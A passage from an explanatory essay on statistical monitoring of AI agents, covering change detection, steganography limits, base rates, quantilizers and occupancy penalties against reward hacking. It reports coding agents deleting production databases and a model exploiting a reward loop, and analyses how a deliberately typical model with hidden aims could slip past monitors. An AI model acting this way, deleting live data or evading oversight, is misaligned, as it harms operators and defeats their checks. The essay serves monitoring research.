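where p is the distribution before the change, q is the distribution after it, and the sum starts at zero. The sum can rise but never fall below zero, so an agent that has behaved innocently for years is never much further from an alarm's threshold than one that started today. That suits the threat of a treacherous turn.

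Statisticians judge such a test by the average time between false alarms and by the average delay before it notices a real change, usually in the worst case. Raising the threshold lengthens both. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, CUSUM comes as close as any method can to the shortest possible worst-case delay, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of his work. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the delay in this limit as

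delay ≈ log γ / D(q‖p)

where γ is the average number of innocent observations between false alarms. For the refunds, let γ be 100,000, which means a false alarm about every eleven months. Its logarithm is 5, and 5 / 0.0017 is about 2,900 refunds, or ten days. A threshold tuned to this particular case could be faster.

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, making false alarms much rarer lengthens it only slightly. Reducing them tenfold, to one in about nine years, adds roughly 600 refunds, or two days, to the delay. Fainter changes take much longer to detect, because they have a smaller KL divergence and the delay is inversely proportional to it.

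An alarm from a change detector means that something has changed, but the cause may be innocent. Xie lists many ordinary reasons for a shift in a language model's behaviour, including new users, new documents and model updates. If a model has had hidden aims since its first day, however, its own record contains no change to detect, so the operator would need to compare it with a record of innocent behaviour from somewhere else.

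### Knowing what to look for

In these examples the operator knew which act to count and how often a harmful agent would perform it. An operator needs such knowledge to use a likelihood-ratio test, which requires a probability distribution for harmful behaviour as well as one for innocent behaviour. Neyman and Pearson proved that no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a higher probability of detecting harmful behaviour.

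If an operator doesn't know which of 1,000 acts will become more common and tests them all, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, about ten tests will go off by chance in every round. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 1%, the operator has to lower the rate for each test to about 1 in 100,000. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in one act then takes more than twice as many observations as it would if the operator knew which act to watch.

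Checking for 1,000 suspected acts instead of one requires a record only twice as long. The increase is this small because the operator has a list of acts to check, and the relevant act is on it. A test for any difference at all has no such list. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved in 2021, in a result that Le Lan and Dinh cite, that no test is guaranteed to beat chance without some assumption about the alternative. Practical tests are therefore better at detecting some differences than others. The typicality test, for example, detects only a change in the average score.

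An operator can make a typicality monitor more sensitive by anticipating how an agent might cause harm, without adding rules about what is forbidden. The monitor would still measure only how unusual the behaviour is, but it would use its limited allowance of false alarms on the acts that matter. If the operator guesses wrong, the monitor may be worse than a general one. For example, a CUSUM test for a rise in refunds without receipts does not help detect a rise in refunds to new accounts.

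The size of the difference also depends on what the test measures. A small change in an agent's actions may have a large effect on its surroundings, and a test could then detect the change sooner from a record of results than from a record of actions.

### The theory of hidden messages

For over forty years, researchers have studied adversaries that deliberately look normal in steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary one. Gustavus Simmons set out the standard problem in 1984. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden reads everything they send each other. The warden will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message, so their letters have to look innocent, which encryption alone can't achieve.

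The warden faces the same statistical question as an AI monitor: does this record come from the innocent source or from the one with something to hide? Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, accordingly defined security by the KL divergence between the two. Let P_C be the distribution of innocent messages and P_S the distribution of messages that carry hidden content. The system is ε-secure if

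D(P_C‖P_S) ≤ ε

and perfectly secure if the divergence is 0, in which case the warden learns nothing by reading the mail. The definition gives a limit on every possible detector. With logarithms to base 2, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε). For ε = 0.01, that is more than 99%.

Alice's protection weakens as she sends more messages. If she sends 1,000 independent messages, each with a divergence of 0.01, the lower limit on the warden's chance of missing her is 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. A related theorem, Stein's lemma, shows that if the warden accepts a fixed false-alarm rate, the best test's chance of a miss falls exponentially with the number of messages, at a rate set by the KL divergence.

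In Cachin's model, the prisoners and the warden all know the two distributions. The warden also knows how the hiding method works, but not the secret key that Alice and Bob share. The warden reads messages but never alters them. The result for repeated messages assumes that Alice hides something in all of them or in none.

Cachin warns that the usefulness of such a model depends on how well it describes real traffic. If innocent messages consisted of random bits, an encrypted message would be perfectly secure, because it looks like random bits too. But no warden would let prisoners send random bits. The operator of an AI agent can likewise decide which kinds of behaviour to permit, instead of treating everything common as normal.

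Perfect security requires an exact match to the distribution of ordinary pictures or messages, and Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, asks whether anybody could realistically know that distribution well enough. For imperfect systems, he explains the square-root law, under which the amount of information someone can safely hide grows only with the square root of the space available. With a hundred times as much innocent material to hide in, a prisoner can safely hide only ten times as much information, so the safe share falls to a tenth of what it was.

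The arithmetic is the same as for the refunds. If m of n elements carry hidden content, the frequencies shift by an amount proportional to m/n. The evidence per element is proportional to (m/n)², so the total over all n elements is about m²/n. This total stays constant when m grows in proportion to the square root of n.

Under the square root law, if the hidden content grows faster than the square root of the record's length, a detector can reach any desired accuracy given a long enough record. If it grows more slowly, every detector gets closer to random guessing as the record lengthens. The simplest version assumes that the innocent material consists of independent random bits, that hiding alters each bit independently with the same probability, and that the altered bits have a different distribution from the original ones. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The Square Root Law of Steganographic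 Capacity for Markov Covers*, proved the law for material in which each element may depend on the one before, though the alterations must still be independent of one another. If hiding leaves the distribution of the material unchanged, the law doesn't apply, and the amount that can be safely hidden grows in proportion to the record's length.

The law also describes real images reasonably well. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) tested it on two large collections of photographs, using hiding and detection methods developed since the previous tests in 2008, and found that it still held. The results suggested that modern methods may allow slightly more hidden data than the law predicts, by a factor that grows very slowly with image size.

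In theory, a monitor can detect an AI model that departs from innocent behaviour in a fixed share of its actions, however small, if the record is long enough and the monitor knows the distributions of both innocent and departing behaviour. To stay undetected as the record grows, the model would have to depart less and less often, so the monitor would limit its behaviour even without ever raising an alarm.

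But the law is about the amount of statistical traces, not the amount of harm. A hidden message needs many small alterations, while an AI agent may do serious damage in one action. A harmful action may also leave no trace in the features that the monitor records, so no evidence would accumulate. The theorems also assume that the detector has more information than real detectors have. Ker calls statistical models of real images very inaccurate, and in 2010 he knew of no good way to pool weak evidence from many separate objects. An operator with thousands of agent sessions has much the same pooling problem.

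### Rare attacks and false alarms

When harmful behaviour is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with an imaginary computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 20 of the million records are traces of an intrusion.

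Suppose 20 of about a million records contain misbehaviour. A monitor with a 70% detection rate flags 14 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it also flags about 1,000 harmless records, so only 14 of about 1,014 alarms, or 1.4%, are real.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 14 | 0.14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
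| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 14 | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 14 | 58% |

A better detection rate hardly helps. If the monitor caught all 20 hostile records at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the share of alarms that were real would rise only from 1.4% to 2%. People tend to overlook this because they judge an alarm by the test's accuracy and forget how rare its target is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

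The practical limit on false alarms depends on the person who reads them. In a longer version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, which seems to indicate that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. He found no such experiments in computer security, and he admits that his figures for the network are subjective. He also compared published results with his target false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The anomaly detectors, all from one 1993 study, had rates at least ten times too high, while a few of the other detectors came close to the target.

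By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an alarm is real equal the odds before the alarm multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. In Axelsson's network, the odds that a record is hostile are 1 to 50,000 before an alarm. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the behaviour that triggers it must be 50,000 times more common among hostile records than among innocent ones. Purchases of expensive goods abroad were 200 times more common among the thieves' payments than among the customer's. That ratio would be far too low for Axelsson's network. If a model matches innocent behaviour exactly, the ratio is 1 and an alarm does not change the odds.

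To reach such a ratio, the operator has to raise the threshold, so the monitor detects fewer hostile records. Suppose innocent records have anomaly scores that follow a bell curve, and hostile records follow the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations. The total variation distance between the two curves is 0.87, so they are quite easy to tell apart by ordinary standards. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the monitor detects 46% of hostile records. At 1 in 100,000, it detects only the most extreme 10%.

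An automatic second check can ease the limit. Suppose a content monitor reviews everything that the typicality monitor flags at 1 in 1,000, passes on 90% of the hostile records and dismisses 99% of the innocent ones. About 13 real alarms and 10 false ones then reach a person each day. This assumes that the content monitor does as well on flagged records as on others, which may be optimistic because the flagged innocent records are unusual. The content monitor also cannot catch the six hostile records that the typicality monitor never flagged.

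The operator can also judge groups of records instead of single ones. Axelsson notes that his scenario fits an intruder who strikes quickly better than one who uses a stolen account for a long time and leaves many more traces. Evidence from a long record can overcome very unfavourable odds. Odds of 1 to 50,000 are −4.7 on the logarithmic scale, and refunds at the doubled rate provide enough evidence to offset this after about 2,800 observations on average. An agent that needs only one harmful action leaves no such record.

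## How much harm a typical choice can do

Even if a single harmful action leaves too little evidence for any test, it may not do much harm, because a model that keeps to normal actions can do only the harm those actions allow. This is the strongest argument for typicality monitoring. It contradicts the second premise of the argument against monitoring, which is that probable behaviour can do the harm.

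### A guarantee from choosing at random

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety, made the hopeful view precise. She was concerned with AI systems that search for the highest-scoring action and find one their designers never wanted. MIRI's *New paper*, which summarises her work, gives the example of an AI built to cure cancer, which might lower cancer rates by giving people some other terminal illness. Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which chooses an action as follows.

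1. The designer specifies a trusted distribution P over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, meaning how well it expects each to serve its goal.
3. It keeps the best actions, up to a fraction q of the total probability under P, and discards the rest.
4. It draws one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their probabilities under P.

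If q is 1, the agent imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes closer to always taking the best action in the distribution.

The actions that survive the third step have a total probability of q, so drawing from them alone divides each one's probability by q. A discarded action has probability 0. If Q is the quantilizer's distribution, then for every action a

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives a limit on the expected harm:

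Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a) c(a)

Suppose the trusted distribution contains a million equally likely actions, one of which is disastrous. Drawing from the whole distribution causes the disaster one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 1/100 draws from the 10,000 highest-scoring actions, so it causes the disaster one time in 10,000 if the disastrous action is among them, and never otherwise. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action would cause the disaster every time if the disastrous action scored highest.

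This works even if nobody knows which action is disastrous. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares it to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The bound also holds for any goal, even a malicious one, because a bad goal can only change which actions reach the final draw.

Best-of-n sampling, a common technique with language models, gives a similar limit. A program draws n responses from a model and returns the one that scores highest. It can return a harmful response only if it has drawn one, so the probability of returning one is at most n times the probability of drawing one in a single try. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this protection weakens as n grows, because more draws make it easier to find a rare exploit.

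### Staying in range and matching frequencies

The guarantee depends on drawing the action at random, but a deliberately typical model chooses its action. An alarm threshold only rules out actions beyond it. In the example, all million actions have the same anomaly score of 6, so no threshold could flag the disastrous one without flagging all the others. The model can therefore take the disastrous action with certainty and set off no alarm. This makes disaster a million times more likely than under the trusted distribution, whereas the quantilizer could make it at most a hundred times more likely.

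| Constraint on the model | Highest possible chance of the disastrous action |
|---|---|
| Match the normal frequencies exactly | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Make no action more than 100 times as likely as normal | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stay within the normal range | Certain |

Combining a goal with a preference for normal actions doesn't restore the guarantee. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers agents that choose the action with the best weighted sum of a score and a measure of normality. If the possible actions form a continuum, the trusted distribution gives any single action a probability of zero, and there is no limit on how much such an agent could lose.

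Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, found that choosing at random improves the worst case. Suppose a robot finds 100 ways to get a high score, and at most five are worthless because the score is wrong. If it picks at random, it will get a worthless one at most 5% of the time, whereas a fixed rule for picking might give it a worthless one every time.

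Staying in range limits the kinds of action a model can take. The card thief who keeps to supermarket payments can't buy the £3,000 watch. Matching frequencies also limits how often the model can take each kind of action, and therefore the total over time. Suppose the online shop's agent issues 300 refunds a day that average £40, with £60 at the top of the normal range. It could pay out £18,000 a day by refunding £60 every time if it only had to stay in range, but about £12,000 if it also had to match the normal frequencies.

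But if the monitor records only the size and time of each refund, neither constraint affects who gets the money. A model that takes each category of action as often as usual can still choose the most harmful action within each category.

The statistical tests for long records would soon pick up an agent that always refunded £60, but not one that did so once.

### Enforcing the frequencies

A defender can get a guarantee for single choices by controlling how the model's output is selected. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and ordinary software then draws one at random using those probabilities. If the model gives a harmful response a high probability, the software can compare that with the probability a trusted model gives the same response.

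Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use this comparison to keep specialised chatbots on topic. They train a small guide model only on text from the intended subject, such as answers to health questions. The main model proposes a response, and the software accepts it only if the main model's probability is not too many times higher than the guide's. After T rejected proposals, the system declines to answer. If L is the main model's probability for a response of N tokens and G is the guide's, the rule for accepting a response is

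log₂(L/G) ≤ kN

where the designer chooses k. The probability that the system returns that response is then at most 2^(kN) × T × G, whatever the user types.

For example, suppose the main model gives each token in two ten-token responses a probability of 0.1. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.05 in the first response and 0.01 in the second, the ratio is about 1,000 for the whole first response and 10 billion for the second. With k = 2, the software accepts ratios up to about a million, so it accepts the first response and rejects the second.

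Emde and colleagues designed the method to defend against hostile users, but the bound doesn't depend on why the main model gives a response a high probability, so it would also apply to a model with hidden aims. It doesn't protect against harmful text that the guide also gives a high probability, so dangerous medical advice in the usual style of a health website might pass.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that compares several models with each other, without assuming that anyone knows which ones are safe. The operator only has to choose s, the number of safe models to count on. In each round, the software picks a model at random, draws a response from it, and works out the probability that each model gives that response. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by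 the average of all of them. If it accepts no response in R rounds, it returns nothing.

Suppose one of three models gives a harmful response a probability of 90%, and the other two each give it a probability of one in a million. The software will draw that response in about 30% of rounds but accept it about once in 300,000 draws. The chance of returning the response in any one round is therefore one in a million, the same as if either safe model were used alone. Over 100 rounds, the chance is at most 1 in 10,000. Over R rounds, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models, which is the quantilizer's bound with R in place of 1/q.

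Kalai and colleagues warn that the responses of even harmless models may overlap very little, in which case the system will often return nothing. The system also discards a response that only one model would give, even if it is better than the others. The bound applies to each prompt separately, so the risk can build up over repeated use.

### Which distribution to trust

How much protection the 1/q bound gives depends on the trusted distribution. If the disastrous action's true share of normal behaviour is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 may take it up to 1% of the time. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its average error or decide how much risk to accept. They also worry that someone could keep lowering q because performance seems to improve, while the risk rises until the system fails,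 possibly without warning.

The operator can partly address this by basing the distribution on what people do, as MIRI suggests, because people already live with the consequences of ordinary human actions. But the operator still has to estimate the distribution from a limited record, and a model that learns to imitate people may make errors of its own.

Ordinary actions may also have large effects that nobody has measured. Carey treats an action's true value as a known score plus a hidden part, and assumes the hidden part is not too bad on average over human demonstrations. If the hidden part can be very bad but only moderately good, a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance. If it can be very good but only moderately bad, the best guarantee comes either from imitating people or from always taking the highest-scoring action. If it has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation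 has any guarantee.

Hidden benefits may offset hidden harms in the demonstrations. Suppose half of all ordinary actions carry a hidden loss of £1,000 and the other half a hidden gain of £1,000. The 1% of actions with the highest known scores might all be ones that lose money. A quantilizer choosing from that 1% would then lose £1,000 every time, while an agent that chose actions at their normal frequencies would break even on average.

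Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the known score was misleading. In all three, the quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximise that score, but their results compared with imitation were mixed.

| Task | Score the agent received | What the designer wanted | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Somewhat worse |
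| Make a simulated robot hop | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at higher q |
| Play video pinball | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

The theory guaranteed the quantilizers' performance only in the pinball task. Carey notes that the quantilizers learned from a limited set of demonstrations and only approximated the ideal distribution, so they could perform below the guaranteed level.

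Some critics object that a quantilizer differs little from an optimizer restricted to short strategies. Suppose the trusted distribution consists of random strings of bits that work as computer programs. Any given n-bit program appears at the start of about one string in 2ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ will do about as well as the best such program. Conversely, the first few times 2ⁿ entries in a numbered list of random strategies will probably include one from the top 2⁻ⁿ. Giving its number takes only slightly more than n bits, so an optimizer with that much output can do as well as the quantilizer. The critics argue that if restricting an optimizer's output doesn't make it safe, quantilizing doesn't either.

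The equivalence is less worrying when the trusted distribution consists of human actions. Suppose people operating a robot by remote control make coffee about half the time. A quantilizer with q = 1/4 picks from the best quarter of their attempts, which is about two bits of choice. It should make coffee more reliably than people do, but it still only does things that a person might have done. If the trusted distribution were random movements instead, most of them would be useless, and q would have to be extremely small before the robot did anything useful. The safety therefore comes from the trusted distribution together with a limit on how strongly the agent can select from it. A deliberately typical model has no such limit. It could pick one action out of a million, which takes about 20 bits of choice, compared with fewer than seven for a quantilizer with q = 1/100.

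Demski and Garrabrant also object that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI's summary offers a partial reply, which is that a quantilizer is unlikely to hand decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very rare in the trusted distribution. This is less reassuring when the agent's ordinary work includes building other AI agents.

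### Harm within ordinary work

How much harm a model can do while behaving typically depends on the work it normally does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by agents built on the company's Claude models. Claude classified the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But the calls included retrieving patients' medical records, deploying fixes to live web applications and trading cryptocurrency. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

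An action that makes up 0.8% of calls has an anomaly score of 2.1, just above the threshold of 2 in the card example. A monitor that recorded only whether each action could be undone would therefore flag the irreversible ones, about 8,000 of these calls. Some would be as ordinary as an email to a customer, which Anthropic gives as an example of an irreversible action. For an agent whose job is to send such emails, irreversible actions would be routine, so the monitor would not flag them.

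An agent may have permission to do much more than its normal work involves. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes rental management software. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted routine task and records a 30-hour outage. According to Techzine, the agent used an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, erasing data on more than 1,200 executives.

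Neither case involved a known hidden aim, and deleting a live database is unusual for a coding agent. A monitor for unusual behaviour might have flagged the PocketOS deletion, but nobody could have responded within nine seconds. To prevent harm that fast, the monitor would have to block unusual actions until someone approved them. But a model that was deliberately behaving normally would avoid such a deletion.

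Some grave harms require an action that normal work never includes. Stealing a large AI model, for example, means copying its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which make up a very large file. Anthropic therefore limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights, and watches for unusual use of bandwidth. It described these controls as preliminary when it introduced them, but expects the limits will eventually be low enough that copying the weights before anyone notices would be very difficult.

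*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a related guarantee for an idealised agent that usually follows its own plan but sometimes lets trusted mentors act instead. With a suitable setting, the agent will never be the first to take an action that fits a given simple description when following its own plan. If the mentors never complete a catastrophic sequence of actions, the agent won't complete one through its own plan either. But the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of action that the mentors have already taken.

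The second premise therefore holds for only some harms. It holds when an agent's ordinary work includes acts that can do grave harm, such as daily changes to live software, unless the monitor records a detail that distinguishes the harmful changes from the rest. It does not hold when grave harm requires an act that normal work never includes and the monitor would notice. An operator can make the premise false for more harms by removing dangerous acts from the agent's normal work, such as by having a separate system approve and install its software changes. This works best against harms that take a single act, because a model might also do harm through a series of individually ordinary steps.

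## Typical steps that lead to untypical outcomes

A series of ordinary actions can be unusual as a whole, like the card thief's many restaurant bills. Each action can also change the situation for later ones. A ship that steers one degree off course will be about ten miles from its route after 600 miles, although a one-degree error is normal at any moment.

How fast such differences grow depends on the task. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when a program learns by copying an expert, small errors in continuous actions such as steering can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that seem benign. The growth is at most polynomial when the actions are discrete tokens, as in a language model's text.

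Compounding also weakens guarantees about single actions. If a model may make each action up to 1.1 times as likely as a trusted agent would, it can make a particular sequence of 100 actions almost 14,000 times as likely.

### Where an agent spends its time

An agent's action distribution gives the probability of each action once the agent is in a certain situation. Its occupancy measure gives how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there, over the long run. For a situation s and an action a, the definition is

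μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of γᵗ over all steps t at which the agent is in s and takes a

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the measure add up to 1. With γ = 0.99, most of the weight falls on roughly the first hundred steps.

Two agents with similar action distributions can have very different occupancy measures. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example whose main part has two states, one good and one bad. The agent nearly always starts in the good state and can never return from the bad one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a trusted agent that has a 1% chance of moving to the bad state at each step spends half its discounted time there. An agent with a 2% chance spends two thirds of its discounted time there.

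If γ is instead 0.999 and the crossing probabilities are 0.1% and 0.2%, the two agents are ten times harder to tell apart at each step, but the shares of time are still a half and two thirds. Making the task longer can bring the action distributions arbitrarily close together without bringing the outcomes any closer.

### Five tasks with a flawed score

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what its designers intended. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually changes its policy to earn more reward. In each of five simulated tasks, the training score was a reasonable guide to the true goal as long as the agent behaved like a trusted policy.

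| Task | Score used in training | True goal | Trusted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging onto a highway | Average speed of all cars | Short journeys | Imitates a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out political cost | Includes political cost | Imitates hand-written and real government strategies |
| Insulin dosing | Favours spending less on insulin | The patient's health | Imitates a standard dosing controller |
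| Chatbot answers | Rating by a small AI model | Rating by a larger one | The chatbot before this training |
| Tomato-watering game | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that are watered | A good policy with 10% random moves |

Without any restraint, the agents did far worse at the true goal than the trusted policies. In the highway task, for example, the agent's car stopped permanently on the slip road. Highway traffic no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rose, but the drivers stuck on the slip road never arrived.

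The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the agent's score when it departs from the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on the action distribution with penalties on the occupancy measure. They tried many strengths of each and measured how well the resulting agents achieved the true goal. The table gives the median of five runs at the best strength. Higher numbers are better, and the highway and insulin results are in thousands.

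| Task | No penalty | Trusted policy | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −10.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 9.2 | 16.4 | 16.9 | Same as action penalty | Not tried |
| Tomatoes | 2.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

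The insulin task shows most clearly why the two kinds of penalty differ. Every five minutes, the agent reads a simulated diabetic patient's glucose level and chooses a dose. Laidlaw and colleagues plot one policy that gives slightly smaller doses than the trusted policy because insulin costs money. The shortfalls add up, and the patient's glucose typically ends far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions is small because each dose is nearly normal, but a penalty on occupancy is large because the trusted policy rarely lets glucose get so far out of range.

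A strong enough action penalty averted the disaster. The two versions Laidlaw and colleagues tried scored −73.4 and −74.8, close to the trusted policy's −72.6, but neither improved on it. The best occupancy penalty let the agent improve on that policy by about a third while keeping the patient safe.

But the results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. With an occupancy penalty five times stronger than the best one, the insulin score fell to −113, worse than the trusted policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best strengths using the true goal, which a designer who has only the flawed score can't do.

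### What the theorems guarantee

A theorem, as well as these experiments, supports penalising occupancy. An agent's average reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the occupancy measure times the reward. Two agents with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same average reward, whatever the reward is. The theorem extends this to agents whose occupancy measures differ somewhat.

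It measures the difference by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀

where μ is the agent's occupancy measure and μ₀ is the trusted policy's. This penalises unfamiliar situations much more heavily than KL divergence does. If an agent visits a situation 1,000 times as often as the trusted policy does, each visit adds 3 to the KL divergence, using base-10 logarithms, but 999 to χ².

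Let r be the correlation between the flawed score and the true goal when the trusted policy is in control. Measure each agent's gains over the trusted policy in standard deviations, also taken under the trusted policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [gain in the flawed score − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

The proof splits the flawed score into a part that follows the true goal and a remainder with variance 1 − r². Moving from one occupancy measure to another can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder therefore accounts for at most √((1 − r²) χ²) of the gain in the flawed score, and any gain beyond that must come from the part that follows the true goal.

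Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25. The amount to subtract is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the flawed score rises by 0.4 standard deviations, the true goal must improve by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. If the flawed score rises by only 0.2, the theorem allows the true goal to get worse.

The theorem applies only to policies that only do things the trusted policy sometimes does. For other policies, the correlation gives no information about the true goal, and the outcome could be arbitrarily bad. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some tasks the theorem can't guarantee any improvement, even though one of the policies it covers is better than the trusted policy.

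No such guarantee is possible for action penalties. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any measure of distance between action distributions, and any penalty strength, there is a task in which some policy beats the trusted one on the penalised score but does worse at the true goal. They prove this by lengthening the task in the two-state example, which brings the agents' choices closer together at each step, until the penalty is smaller than the gain in the flawed score.

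Action penalties did nearly as well as occupancy penalties in the highway task. For a chatbot that gives a single answer to each prompt, the distances used by the two penalties are identical, because the answer has no effect on which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the distances to differ once developers trained language models on long conversations and tool use. An agent that edits files or sends messages changes the situations it will face later, as the insulin agent does.

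### From penalties to monitors

The agents in these experiments were pursuing a flawed score and had no reason to look normal. A deliberately typical model might try to keep its effects on the world normal as well as its actions. The penalties also applied during training, when they could change how the agent turned out, whereas monitoring relies on the record of an agent that is already trained.

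The mathematics of occupancy doesn't depend on an agent's motive, though. In the example with two states, χ² is 0.11, and the time a trusted agent spends in the bad state has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average can therefore shift by at most 0.5 × √0.11, or about 0.17, which is the rise from a half to two thirds. A model that matched the trusted agent's occupancy measure exactly could do no more harm on average than the trusted agent does, even if it meant to. This limits the second premise of the argument against monitoring, that probable behaviour can do the harm. This limit on harm holds only if the situations in the occupancy measure include whatever makes an outcome harmful. An occupancy measure for insulin doses alone, without glucose levels, would miss most of the danger.

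An operator also has to estimate occupancy from data. To do this, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's situations and actions from the trusted policy's. In the insulin task, each round of training used 100,000 steps, which is nearly a year of treatment for one patient at one dose every five minutes. A simulator can produce that much data quickly, but the operator of a working agent may have to wait for it to accumulate.

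Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original method trained its discriminator too little. The penalised agents still visited some situations that the trusted policy never did, which the penalty should have prevented. More training made such visits much rarer. In the pandemic and insulin tasks the discriminator detected none, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare events. Their upper bound on the estimation error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

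The highway, pandemic and insulin simulations come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which also tested monitors directly. The researchers trained between 10 and 23 policies for each of five traffic and pandemic tasks, and one researcher labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic based on its results. Their detectors followed an unknown policy through a task and, at regular steps, measured how far its action distribution was from a trusted policy's in the same situation. The detectors did not check whether the trusted policy would have got into that situation.

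One detector averaged these distances over the whole task. Its AUROC was between 75% and 89% on three tasks, but 53% and 45% on the other two, about as good as guessing. One of those two was the pandemic task, where a second detector, which used the gap between the largest and smallest distances, scored 88%. A few large distances can have little effect on an average over many ordinary steps. But the second detector scored only 57% on a traffic task where averaging scored 75%, so neither method was reliable on every task. These figures are rough because there were so few policies, and none of the policies was trying to avoid detection.

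Pan and colleagues also point out that if developers use a detector in training, the agent will be optimised against it, so the detector has to withstand attack. An occupancy penalty that works well in training may therefore be less useful afterwards as independent evidence that the agent is safe.

Sometimes a simple record of where an agent has been is enough to reveal an untypical outcome. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into small grid games without explaining the goal. In one game, the agent earns points by stepping on arrow tiles and is meant to go round a track. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini settled after 36 steps into moving back and forth between two cells, collecting the same reward each time. The model noted the oscillation in its written reasoning but carried on. Each move was ordinary, but a timeline of the cells it visited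 makes the loop easy to see.

A monitor can also catch some of these failures from actions alone if it adds up evidence over many steps, as a CUSUM test does. An insulin agent that slightly underdoses every time would leave a long record of small departures in the same direction. But the monitor would have to be designed to look for low doses, while the patient's glucose reading shows the result whatever the cause.

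### Improvement is also unusual

An agent that finds a better way to do its job will also reach situations that the trusted policy seldom reaches. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) argue that an occupancy penalty strong enough to stop reward hacking often stops these improvements too.

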